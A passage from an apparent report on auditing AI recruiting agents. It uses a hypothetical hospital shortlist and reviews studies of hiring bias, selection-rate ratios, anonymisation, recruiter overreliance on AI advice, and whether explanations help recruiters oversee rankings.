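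- Among people aged 46–55, the ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.77, the widest gender gap of any age group.
- Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.30 compared with men, but with only 285 records, this reflects about ten shortlistings.

Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they never registered, searches excluded them, or someone removed them from the dataset. TalentClue offers age and sex as search filters, and the agency kept no record of when its analysts used these filters or who was missing from the results.

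The audit doesn't show that software caused these gaps. It has no data on skills or experience, so qualifications may explain some of the differences, and the analysts' own choices affected every shortlist. It also covers a period before recruiters began using chat models. But an agent now does much of what those analysts did, including turning a vacancy into filters. If the agent doesn't record the filters and the people they remove, the hospital won't be able to explain a gap any better than Barcelona Activa can.

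The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone. An audit from 2017 would therefore have been a poor guide to searches in 2022.

### The selection-rate ratio at the hospital

A selection-rate ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Galdón-Clavell also uses 0.8 as a benchmark but notes that EU and Spanish law set no such threshold.

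At the hospital, the hard filters passed 240 of the 400 women and 460 of the 600 men, and the final shortlist has 5 women and 15 men.

| Stage | Women | Men | Ratio | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard filters | 240 of 400 (60%) | 460 of 600 (76.7%) | 0.78 | 0.71–0.86 | 5.6 |
| Ranking | 5 of 240 (2.1%) | 15 of 460 (3.3%) | 0.64 | 0.24–1.74 | 0.9 |
| Whole process | 5 of 400 (1.25%) | 15 of 600 (2.5%) | 0.50 | 0.18–1.37 | 1.4 |

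The interval gives the range of underlying ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The value z is the gap between the two rates divided by the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall rate. For the whole process, the gap is 1.25 percentage points and chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.90, so z is about 1.4. A z above 2 would rarely arise by chance, but a gap at least as large as this one would arise by chance about one time in six. An exact test, which is more reliable with numbers this small, gives about one in four.

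The lowest ratio, 0.50, is weak evidence because it would have been 0.81 if two of the men's places had gone to women. The filter ratio of 0.78 is closer to parity but is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million times. The filters also affected far more people. If women had passed them at the same rate as men, about 67 more women would have reached the ranking.

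A recruiter who sees only the overall figure of 0.50 might dismiss it as bad luck or blame the ranking, where the evidence of a gap is weakest. With figures for each stage, she would know to check the filters, and with separate counts for each rule, she would know which rule to examine. That rule may be justified, for example if the job requires SQL and fewer of the women know it. But if most of the gap comes from a rule against recent career breaks, the hospital could drop the rule and run the ranking again, provided the recruiter gets the figures while the vacancy is still open.

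### Hiding names from recruiters

The hospital can calculate these figures only if it knows applicants' gender, but a common way to prevent discrimination is to hide it. There is good evidence that recruiters react to applicants' names, which they can't do if the names are hidden. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on a recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer messages than other citizens.

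Hiding names is less effective with a language model because other details can reveal the same information. Zhao and Wei list schools, employers, locations, languages and career gaps. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. Chen and Xiao report that the languages listed on those résumés were the main clue to a candidate's background, so in their own study they gave every candidate the same language entry. Their models still identified it 76% of the time from the description of activities and interests. They were always right with explicit cues, but their accuracy fell to between 9% and 69% with the faintest ones.

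An AI can identify a group without penalising it. In Chen and Xiao's scoring test, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100. Removing the whole activities section would protect against a small risk and could delete relevant evidence, such as running a local charity's accounts. The case for hiding names from the human reviewer is stronger, because the reviewer gains nothing from seeing them at this stage.

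But if the employer deletes the group data, the filter will still remove the same women and nobody will be able to calculate the ratio of 0.78. The practical solution is to keep the data away from the people and systems that choose candidates. Applicants can give their gender, age or disability on a separate, voluntary form that the hospital uses only to produce counts. A narrow provision in EU law now allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias, but not to rank people.

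Many applicants will leave the form blank. In Barcelona, gender was missing from 24% of the records. A disabled applicant may reasonably fear that the recruiter will see the answer. The count should show "not stated" as its own group, because a ratio based only on those who answered could be wrong if the others fared differently.

When candidates haven't reported their race or gender, people or software can try to infer it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had no self-reported data for *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, so they asked people to judge applicants' race and gender from videos. The paper's supplement reports 98% agreement on gender and 90% on race. The accuracy of software working from text can vary much more between groups. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify candidates' groups from their résumés, the models were right at least 98.5%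 of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 48% for Native American and 8% for White candidates, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Inference also creates a sensitive record about someone who may have chosen not to provide one, and it helps little with a disability that the CV doesn't mention.

### Group totals and small pools

Totals let the recruiter see that 240 of 400 women passed the filters without learning which applicants are women. This works well for a pool of 1,000, but small counts can identify people. If the report shows that one disabled person reached a shortlist of three, the recruiter may guess who it is. Live totals are riskier, because if she removes a candidate and the number of women falls from five to four, she learns that candidate's gender. The agent should withhold very small counts and update the totals only at set points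 in the process.

Withholding small counts protects applicants but also hides results for the groups we know least about. Combining similar vacancies helps. If the hospital filled ten analyst posts with the same numbers each time, the overall ratio would still be 0.50, but z would rise from 1.4 to 4.4, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The combined figure should cover only vacancies that used similar filters, because averaging across different filters could hide a bad rule in one search. A recruiter with a single small vacancy may have too little data to tell whether the shortlist disadvantages a group, and may have to check the rules directly.

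Recruiters can also respond to totals with the wrong correction. A recruiter who sees 5 women and 15 men might swap two names to improve the ratio, which makes gender a reason for choosing someone and leaves the filter in place for the next search. Software can make a similar adjustment. Zhao and Wei describe a method used in LinkedIn's talent search that reorders the top results to match a mix of groups that someone has to choose. If an agent reorders candidates this way, the recruiter needs to know, because a candidate's position no longer depends only on how well they match the job.

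## Do recruiters notice and correct a flawed shortlist?

Employers who use a recruiting agent generally count on the recruiter to catch its mistakes, but the evidence that recruiters do so is mixed. In one large experiment, people who received biased advice mostly copied it. At a Danish recruitment company, though, recruiters contacted a more balanced set of candidates than its AI recommended. The hospital most needs to know whether its recruiter would notice that the analyst in 12th place doesn't know SQL, or that ten good applicants never reached the list, and neither study tested this.

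A recruiter reviewing a shortlist can err by accepting a wrong recommendation, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting a correct one. An employer that counts only how often she overrides the agent can't tell useful corrections from new mistakes.

### An experiment with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario had five male candidates. Two White candidates and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were about equally qualified, and the fifth had a résumé written for a different job. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview before the résumés disappeared.

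Participants had no advice in the first scenario. In the other three, the screen showed which candidates an AI recommended. The researchers set these recommendations themselves to control how strongly the supposed AI favoured one group. The moderate level of bias copied the preferences of the three real models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

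With four suitable people and three places, participants had to take two from one group and one from the other. The results show how often White candidates got the majority. These are the figures for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

| AI advice | Share of recommendations for White candidates | Scenarios where participants chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
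| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favours the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants had no measurable preference. With moderately biased advice, they matched the AI almost exactly, whichever group it favoured.

Participants always had to choose at least one person from each group, so the 90% figure does not mean near-total exclusion. In 100 such scenarios, they would choose 190 of the 200 White candidates and 110 of the 200 others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allows is 0.50. With the moderate advice, the ratio is about 0.71, which would still be a warning sign in US practice.

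Thinking poorly of the AI's advice did little to stop participants from following it. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor still chose a White majority about 45 percentage points less often when the AI severely favoured the other group than when they had no advice. Among those who called the advice unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched a common stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice after they had finished.

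The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't lead these participants to a worse choice. Someone with four minutes and no other way to separate the candidates could reasonably use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker. The AI never recommended the unqualified fifth candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch an obvious error by the AI. Even without a recommendation, participants chose that candidate in 15% of the original trials, which the researchers then excluded, so some people evidently weren't reading closely.

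### Recruiters at Jobindex

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 real recruiting jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI recommender has offered them a list of 100 candidates at the start of each job, which they can go through before searching or skip. Recruiters used the list in 37,070 of the jobs studied.

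The study divides the selection rate for women by the selection rate for men. It defines the AI's top picks for each job as the same number of candidates from the top of the list as the recruiter later contacted, an average of 23.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list, in total | 0.85 |
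| Of these, chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found in the recruiter's own later searches | 0.88 |

The best evidence that recruiters changed the outcome comes from the jobs where they used the list. On those jobs, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top picks and 0.79 for the people recruiters chose from the same list. Both figures cover the same jobs, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap.

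The evidence that recruiters do better with the AI than without it is weaker. The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, but the averages in its table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how hard it was to fill. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't. That difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and it could account for most of the advantage.

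Kaya and Bogers also found that the ratios rose over time on jobs where recruiters used the list, and they suggest that recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top picks also became more balanced, although nobody retrained the model, probably because the mix of CVs in the database had changed.

The study can't show whether recruiters corrected errors. The ratio compares the candidates with everyone whose CV was online, whatever their occupation, so a ratio of 0.70 doesn't mean the AI passed over equally qualified women. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired either. It does record replies, and about 15% of the people contacted responded positively. Jobs with more balanced lists got very slightly more positive replies, so the balance doesn't seem to have made candidates less interested.

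### Why the results differ

The participants in the experiment had to choose three of five people, and the four suitable ones differed in little except race and the AI's recommendation. Jobindex recruiters, by contrast, could ignore any name on the AI's list and look for someone else. The averages suggest that very roughly a quarter of the people contacted on these jobs came from the list and the rest from the recruiters' own searches. A biased list does less harm when recruiters find most of the candidates themselves.

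The AI in the experiment was also more biased than the Jobindex recommender. Even at the moderate level of bias, it gave White candidates 74% of its recommendations for high-status jobs, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 0.36. The Jobindex recommender's ratio was 0.70, not far below the ratio recruiters produced alone.

The résumés in the experiment signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. Jobindex hides names, photos, gender and dates of birth from its recruiters, which makes it harder for them to act on their own preferences, but also harder to see that the AI has recommended few women. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have been aiming for a diverse list, consciously or not, but a simpler possibility is that a separate search finds different people.

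Professional experience is a less convincing explanation. Most participants in the experiment were not recruiters, but hiring experience made no detectable difference to their choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) that professionals can also adopt an AI's bias. Their 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals who made hiring decisions earned more if the applicant they chose had done well on an arithmetic task.

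These professionals slightly favoured women without AI but favoured men with the biased AI, so they picked up some of its bias. Yet they made little use of the advice, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

The researchers had also warned participants with the biased system that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as readily as participants with the fair system followed theirs. So a general notice that "this tool may be biased" is unlikely to be enough for the hospital's recruiter. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of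 Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a European Commission summary of the study, recommends giving them that guidance and data on their own decisions.

### Do recruiters relax when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, on maths ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were correct. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before judging the 32 that counted. The experiment predates recruiting agents built on chat models, but it's still one of the few with professional recruiters and known answers.

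Dell'Acqua expected recruiters to put in less effort as the AI improved, and used a simple model to show how this could lead to worse decisions. Checking a candidate takes effort, so a recruiter checks only if she is unsure enough for it to be worthwhile. Suppose she checks whenever the AI estimates a 20% to 80% chance that a candidate is good. If a weaker AI estimates 75%, she checks and gets the right answer. If a stronger AI estimates 85%, she accepts the candidate without checking and is wrong 15% of the time.

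Recruiters spent less time on each application with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one. They also did worse on a score that combined accuracy with confidence, although the difference in the share of correct decisions was not significant. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the less accurate AI.

The popular lesson from this experiment is that employers should use a worse AI to keep recruiters alert, but the numbers don't support it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimated the accuracy of each group from the paper's regression results:

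| Support | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters using the stronger AI made about 26 mistakes per 100 applications, compared with the 15 they would have made by accepting all its recommendations. They added about 11 more mistakes than they fixed. With the weaker AI, they fixed about as many mistakes as they added.

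Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who checks always gets the right answer. But in the experiment, recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, probably because CVs contain little information about maths ability. Extra attention helps only when the recruiter has something useful to look at. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the two AI systems were described slightly differently ("very pleased" versus "pleased", for example) and the result was only just significant. He is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

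Data from real employers also suggests that overrides can do harm. Zhao and Wei cite Hoffman and colleagues (2018), who studied job tests at 15 service-sector firms and found that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. Zhao and Wei add that this doesn't mean less human discretion is better everywhere. An agent's ranking also differs from a test score, and a recruiter who finds an invented qualification in an AI-written summary has good reason to reject the recommendation.

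### Feeling in control

These studies all concern the choice of candidates, but AI can influence a decision well before that. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters, most of whom felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. Yet several described relying on AI output that they rarely checked. One used an agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and said she could "almost blindly" move those applicants on to an interview. She felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. Another said she didn't need to double-check who her AI filter had excluded. A third put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files and said that hardly anyone went back to the transcripts.

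A recruiting director described a team that used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that its seventh item didn't belong. The item distorted the candidates' rankings, and the team then wondered whether they should have asked about it in the interviews.

To find this kind of error, a recruiter has to compare the agent's criteria with the original brief, preferably before the search starts. Comparing candidates with the criteria won't reveal it, because the criteria themselves are wrong. If the hospital's agent has turned the preference for health-sector experience into a requirement, all 20 people on the list may still meet the agent's criteria.

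Some recruiters were also losing practice at the work needed to check the AI. One no longer wanted to read full résumés, and a junior recruiter worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Others had stopped trusting polished applications and relied on gut instinct or a candidate's fit with the company culture. Instinct and culture fit give them a reason to override the AI, but not necessarily a good one. The interviews can't show how common any of this is.

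### Judging candidates before seeing the rank

Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output. In practice, the hospital's recruiter could read the 20 CVs in random order, rate each one, and only then see the agent's scores and ranking.

The main argument for recording a recruiter's rating before she sees the agent's is that two independent judgements contain more information than one judgement and a copy of it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. Recording the first rating also shows exactly when the recruiter changed her mind, so the hospital can find cases where she was right at first and the agent changed her mind. For the same reason, freelance workers labelling images in the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had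 to choose a label before seeing the AI's recommendation. But those workers knew that someone could track how often they adopted the advice, and a recruiter who knows this may stick to her first rating to look competent.

People who make their own judgment first can still be influenced by an AI's afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessment and then saw an AI's. On average they moved about halfway towards it, so an expert who estimated 40 and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would typically settle near 50. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but it carries half of the AI's error into the final answer.

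People may also change their minds for the wrong reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut participants' odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis covered only 27 people, and neither this study nor the pathology one involved recruiters. Still, it suggests that recruiters could keep or abandon their first rating of a candidate partly because of how confident they feel, whether or not the rating is good.

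If the hospital's recruiter judges the 20 shortlisted candidates first, she needs 20 minutes at one minute per CV, about the pace Wilson and colleagues chose to match real screening. Rating all 700 applicants who passed the filters would take almost 12 hours. However, she already knows that the agent chose all 20, so her ratings are not fully independent unless the hospital mixes in some applicants who were not shortlisted.

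The method is most useful if the hospital decides in advance what to do when the two judgements differ. If the recruiter simply replaces the agent's rating with hers, the hospital risks introducing new mistakes, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment. It would be better for her to recheck the CV for the specific qualification they disagree about.

### Searching after seeing the list

Recruiters can find candidates the AI left out by running their own search, but not by rating the 20 it shortlisted. At Jobindex, the candidates that recruiters found in their own searches after looking at the AI's list had the highest ratio of women to men, 0.88. Recruiters who skipped the list and only searched had a ratio of 0.81. Kaya and Bogers think that looking at the list first improves the later search, but they couldn't establish how, and the jobs in the two groups differed. Their study doesn't include recruiters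 who searched first and saw the AI's list afterwards, so it can't show which order is better.

The search at Jobindex was also separate from the AI. It used keywords and filters, with no AI ranking, so it was unlikely to miss exactly the same people as the recommender. But if the hospital's recruiter searches with the model that produced the shortlist, she may get mostly the same names.

The recruiter would find the ten good analysts whom the SQL filter removed if she searched for the database product named in their CVs, but only if the search covered all 1,000 applicants, not just the 700 who passed the filter.

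This kind of search takes time. Jobindex recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs for each job. An employer that bought an agent to reduce the number of profiles its recruiters read may not want them to spend that time. A search focused on the filters that removed the most people would be shorter, though no study here has tested it.

### Taking a bias test first

Wilson and colleagues also had participants take an implicit association test, some before the screening task and some after. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case racial groups and high or low status. Participants who took it first selected candidates who defied the stereotype for the job, such as Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. Many employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

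This is weak support for making recruiters take the test. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the specific comparisons behind the 13% was significant on its own. Participants' test scores also didn't predict whom they chose. Perhaps the test only reminded them about stereotypes, in which case a short notice might work as well. The session lasted about 25 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect would last through a working week.

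The test also pushes people away from common stereotypes, whatever the AI's actual bias. A recruiter trained to resist them might overlook or add to an AI's bias towards women or Black candidates, a slight bias that many recent chat models have. The test wouldn't help with the hospital's SQL filter either.

### How much time review needs

Recruiters probably rely more on the AI when they're short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts appeared to be drawn more strongly towards the AI's answer under time pressure. The four-minute limit in the résumé experiment may have had the same effect, but every participant had the same limit, so we can't tell how they would have chosen with more time. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this explains why the ratios varied from month to month, but they didn't measure it directly.

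More time alone doesn't guarantee better decisions. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked faster in the second half of the scored applications and were about as accurate as in the first half. A rule that keeps each profile open for at least a minute wouldn't show whether the recruiter had read it.

The number of candidates may matter more than the time allowed for each. In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters had few enough applications to read each one in detail. In the second, they received thousands, and the researchers thought they would have to take shortcuts. Recruiters could focus on people who had passed the AI interview, or use the automated résumé score if they had no interview results. Either way, they would not be checking the AI's judgement of the people they skipped.

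Zhao and Wei consider human review weak evidence of oversight unless the reviewer has the time, authority and information to correct the system. The hospital can easily give its recruiter an hour to review 20 candidates and the authority to change the list. But reading the other 980 applications at a minute each would take her more than 16 hours, so she depends on the agent's disclosures for information about most of the people it turned down.

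## Do explanations help recruiters understand a ranking?

An explanation of the ranking could make the hospital's recruiter feel better informed, help her read the ranking correctly, or help her choose better candidates. Researchers measure the first effect with ratings, the second with factual questions and the third by counting correct decisions. Explanations tend to raise the ratings much more than they improve the answers or decisions. Feeling better informed is a weak safeguard, because several of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed already felt in control of AI output they rarely checked.

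### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the agent ranks one analyst 12th out of 700, and the recruiter wants to know why. It could offer her:

- **Important features**, which name what counted most for this candidate: "Ranked 12th mainly because of SQL, six years as an analyst and a statistics degree."
- **A what-if explanation** (researchers call it a counterfactual), which names a change that would have altered the result: "With a health-sector job on the CV, this candidate would have ranked 5th."
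- **Ranking criteria**, which describe how the system works in general: "Applicants are ranked on skills, experience and education, with most weight on skills."

The recruiter can check the important features against the CV, for example by looking for SQL. The what-if explanation shows how heavily the agent weighs health-sector experience, which the brief lists only as "ideal". The ranking criteria are the same for all 700 applicants, so they don't explain why this one came 12th. All three help only if the reasons they give are the ones the agent actually used.

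### A test with 410 HR managers

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested all three kinds on 410 HR managers in Germany. They started from a dashboard that a vendor uses in its advertising. It shows a grade and a skill-match score for each applicant, but doesn't explain why the person in first place has an A despite a much lower skill match than the people below.

Kalff and Simbeck recreated part of this dashboard and made three more versions, each with one kind of explanation. Every participant assessed the plain version first and then one of the others. They rated how trustworthy, clear and useful each version was, and answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills."

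Each of the three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The improvement was statistically significant only among people with medium or high AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skill to understand and assess AI systems. Participants rated their own literacy on 15 statements, such as one about whether they could explain how AI applications make decisions.

The results were different for the factual questions. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, first with the plain dashboard and then with the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

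| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What-if | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Random guessing would get about 1.7 right, so most groups did only moderately better than guessing, with or without an explanation. What-if explanations lowered the scores of people with little AI knowledge, and ranking criteria lowered everyone's.

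The one large gain, from 1.98 to 3.35, may partly reflect a low starting score. All nine groups saw the same plain dashboard, and this group scored lowest on it. The other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck note the difference and suspect that something was unusual about the group. If it had started at about 2.4, like the other two, the gain would have been about one question instead of 1.4. That would still be the largest gain in the study, but one unusual group is weak evidence for putting important features on every screen.

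The declines are uncertain too. The study made nine such comparisons, and the declines among people with low AI literacy were only just significant. Nobody saw the plain dashboard twice, so fatigue or practice could also have changed the second score. Comparing the explanations with each other avoids most of that problem, and people who saw important features scored higher than those who saw ranking criteria at every level of AI literacy.

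Participants who rated their AI literacy highest did worst on the plain dashboard, and Kalff and Simbeck suggest they may have been overconfident. An employer that wants its most AI-literate recruiter to oversee the agent should therefore test recruiters' knowledge, because relying on self-ratings could select the wrong person.

Kalff and Simbeck also looked at the images vendors use to advertise their dashboards. Most of the dashboards advertised as AI tools didn't mark their results as AI output, and they gave scores for traits such as performance or resignation risk without explaining them. The actual products may show more. But a recruiter who doesn't know that software produced a score has little reason to question it.

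### Explanations when the AI is wrong

Someone can read a dashboard correctly and still choose the wrong candidate. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) measured the choices participants made when screening 16 two-page résumés for a quality manager's job at a car company. The researchers wrote the résumés so that exactly half of the applicants met the criteria, and the AI's advice was right 75% of the time.

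Two of the experiments explained the advice with a heatmap, which shaded the words in the résumé that the AI treated as important. Another used a bar for each criterion, green if the candidate fully met it and red if not.

| Explanation | Correct decisions without advice | With advice alone | With advice and explanation | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
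| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Bars | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |

The last column combines people who saw an explanation with people who didn't, because explanations made no significant difference. When the advice was wrong, both groups did about ten points worse than people who had no advice. Unlimited time didn't help people use the heatmaps. The bars made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

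The bars also resemble the verdicts that some recruiting agents display beside each requirement. If the agent has wrongly given the hospital's 12th-placed analyst a green bar for SQL, the bar could reassure the recruiter about a skill she ought to check. The participants in these three experiments were students, and no more than half had worked in HR. In an earlier experiment without explanations, though, HR employees followed wrong advice about as often as students did.

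Recruiters sometimes know things that the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted who should get a job, based on ratings for education and experience. Halfway through, the researchers also gave them a rating for personality fit and told them that the AI didn't have it. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

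| What participants saw of the AI's reasoning | Agreement with the AI, once they knew more than it did | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short version | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long version | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The extra rating helped everyone, but it helped less when the screen showed the AI's reasoning. The hospital's recruiter would be in the same position if the hiring manager had told her by phone that the team can teach newcomers about health data. A fluent paragraph about an analyst's lack of health-sector experience could lead her to give that call too little weight. Deciding first did not prevent the effect, so an employer shouldn't count on that safeguard alone. But the task was artificial, with three numbers per candidate and a formula that determined the right answer. Experienced recruiters might give more weight to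 what they know.

A smaller study suggests that people may not take in an explanation's content at all. In *Creating Healthy Friction*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) gave 30 people, ten of them recruiters, both real explanations of job matches and explanations with randomly assigned weights. The recruiters rated the real ones 7.2 out of 10 for transparency and the random ones 6.7. Neither this difference nor any other was significant. Some participants read their own reasoning into the text, naming a candidate's similar work experience as the main factor in the match even when the random explanation gave it below-average importance. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, and only seven people changed their choice between rounds, partly because both rounds used the same list.

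### When persuasion helps

Explanations that merely make people follow the AI more often can still improve decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose a share *a* of its advice is correct, and an explanation makes people *d* percentage points more likely to follow good and bad advice alike. The share of correct decisions then changes by:

(2a − 1) × d

If the AI is right 75% of the time and people follow it 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change.

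Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. So explanations helped them judge more prices correctly but didn't make them detectably better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

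An employer might reasonably accept that trade-off for the whole pool, where the agent can probably tell a strong analyst from one who meets none of the criteria. But around the cutoff, the choice between the 20th and 21st candidates may be close to random. A persuasive explanation of that choice would make the recruiter more confident in it without improving it.

Evaluators of business ideas responded in a similar way. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Evaluators did better with AI than without it. Adding written reasons made them follow the AI more but didn't improve their decisions, and there were signs that it led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. Recruiters who are given written reasons could likewise reject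 good candidates with unusual careers.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show how the AI reached its result. Some participants saw one assessment based on the car's photos and another based on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. Matching ticks beside a candidate's name could mislead a recruiter in the same way, particularly if one model produced them all and made the same mistake in reading the CV each time.

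### Does more disclosure overload recruiters?

Disclosing more could make oversight worse if recruiters stop reading. One recruiter quoted in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023) said, "I don't want to know anything I don't need to know." Another liked having more text because it provided something to talk about on the phone. Recruiters in that study wanted to use explanations to defend a match to a client or a supervisor. An explanation written for that purpose would give reasons in the candidate's favour, so it may not help a recruiter who is checking the match for weak points.

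The experiments give the overload objection some support. Kalff and Simbeck think the ranking criteria overwhelmed people, and some participants in Cecil and colleagues' study found the heatmaps too complex. But neither study varied the amount of information while keeping its content the same. Gao, Xu and Liu have proposed an experiment comparing rich and lean explanations in AI hiring, which would test the objection more directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the short version of the reasoning increased agreement with the AI about as much as the long one. Shortening an explanation saves the recruiter time but doesn't make her less likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

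The content of a disclosure may matter more than its length. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two source documents on the same screen with one click. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right, though they used them less when they also had a written explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were external links, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. So a recruiter is probably more likely to check a claim about a candidate's SQL skills if the relevant CV passage is on the screen than if she has to open the file. However, fact-checking differs from hiring, and people can find evidence useful and still decide wrongly.

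Participants in the study by Schellingerhout and colleagues found the explanations too generic. They wanted explicit references to the CV and the vacancy, for example that the job requires two years of experience and the candidate has them. A line like that is short, and the recruiter can verify it.

### How to test a disclosure

An employer or vendor can find out whether recruiters understand a screen by asking them factual questions about it, as Kalff and Simbeck did. For the hospital's shortlist, the questions could be:

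- Is health-sector experience mandatory or preferred?
- Which filter removed the most applicants?
- Does the CV of the person in 12th place mention SQL?
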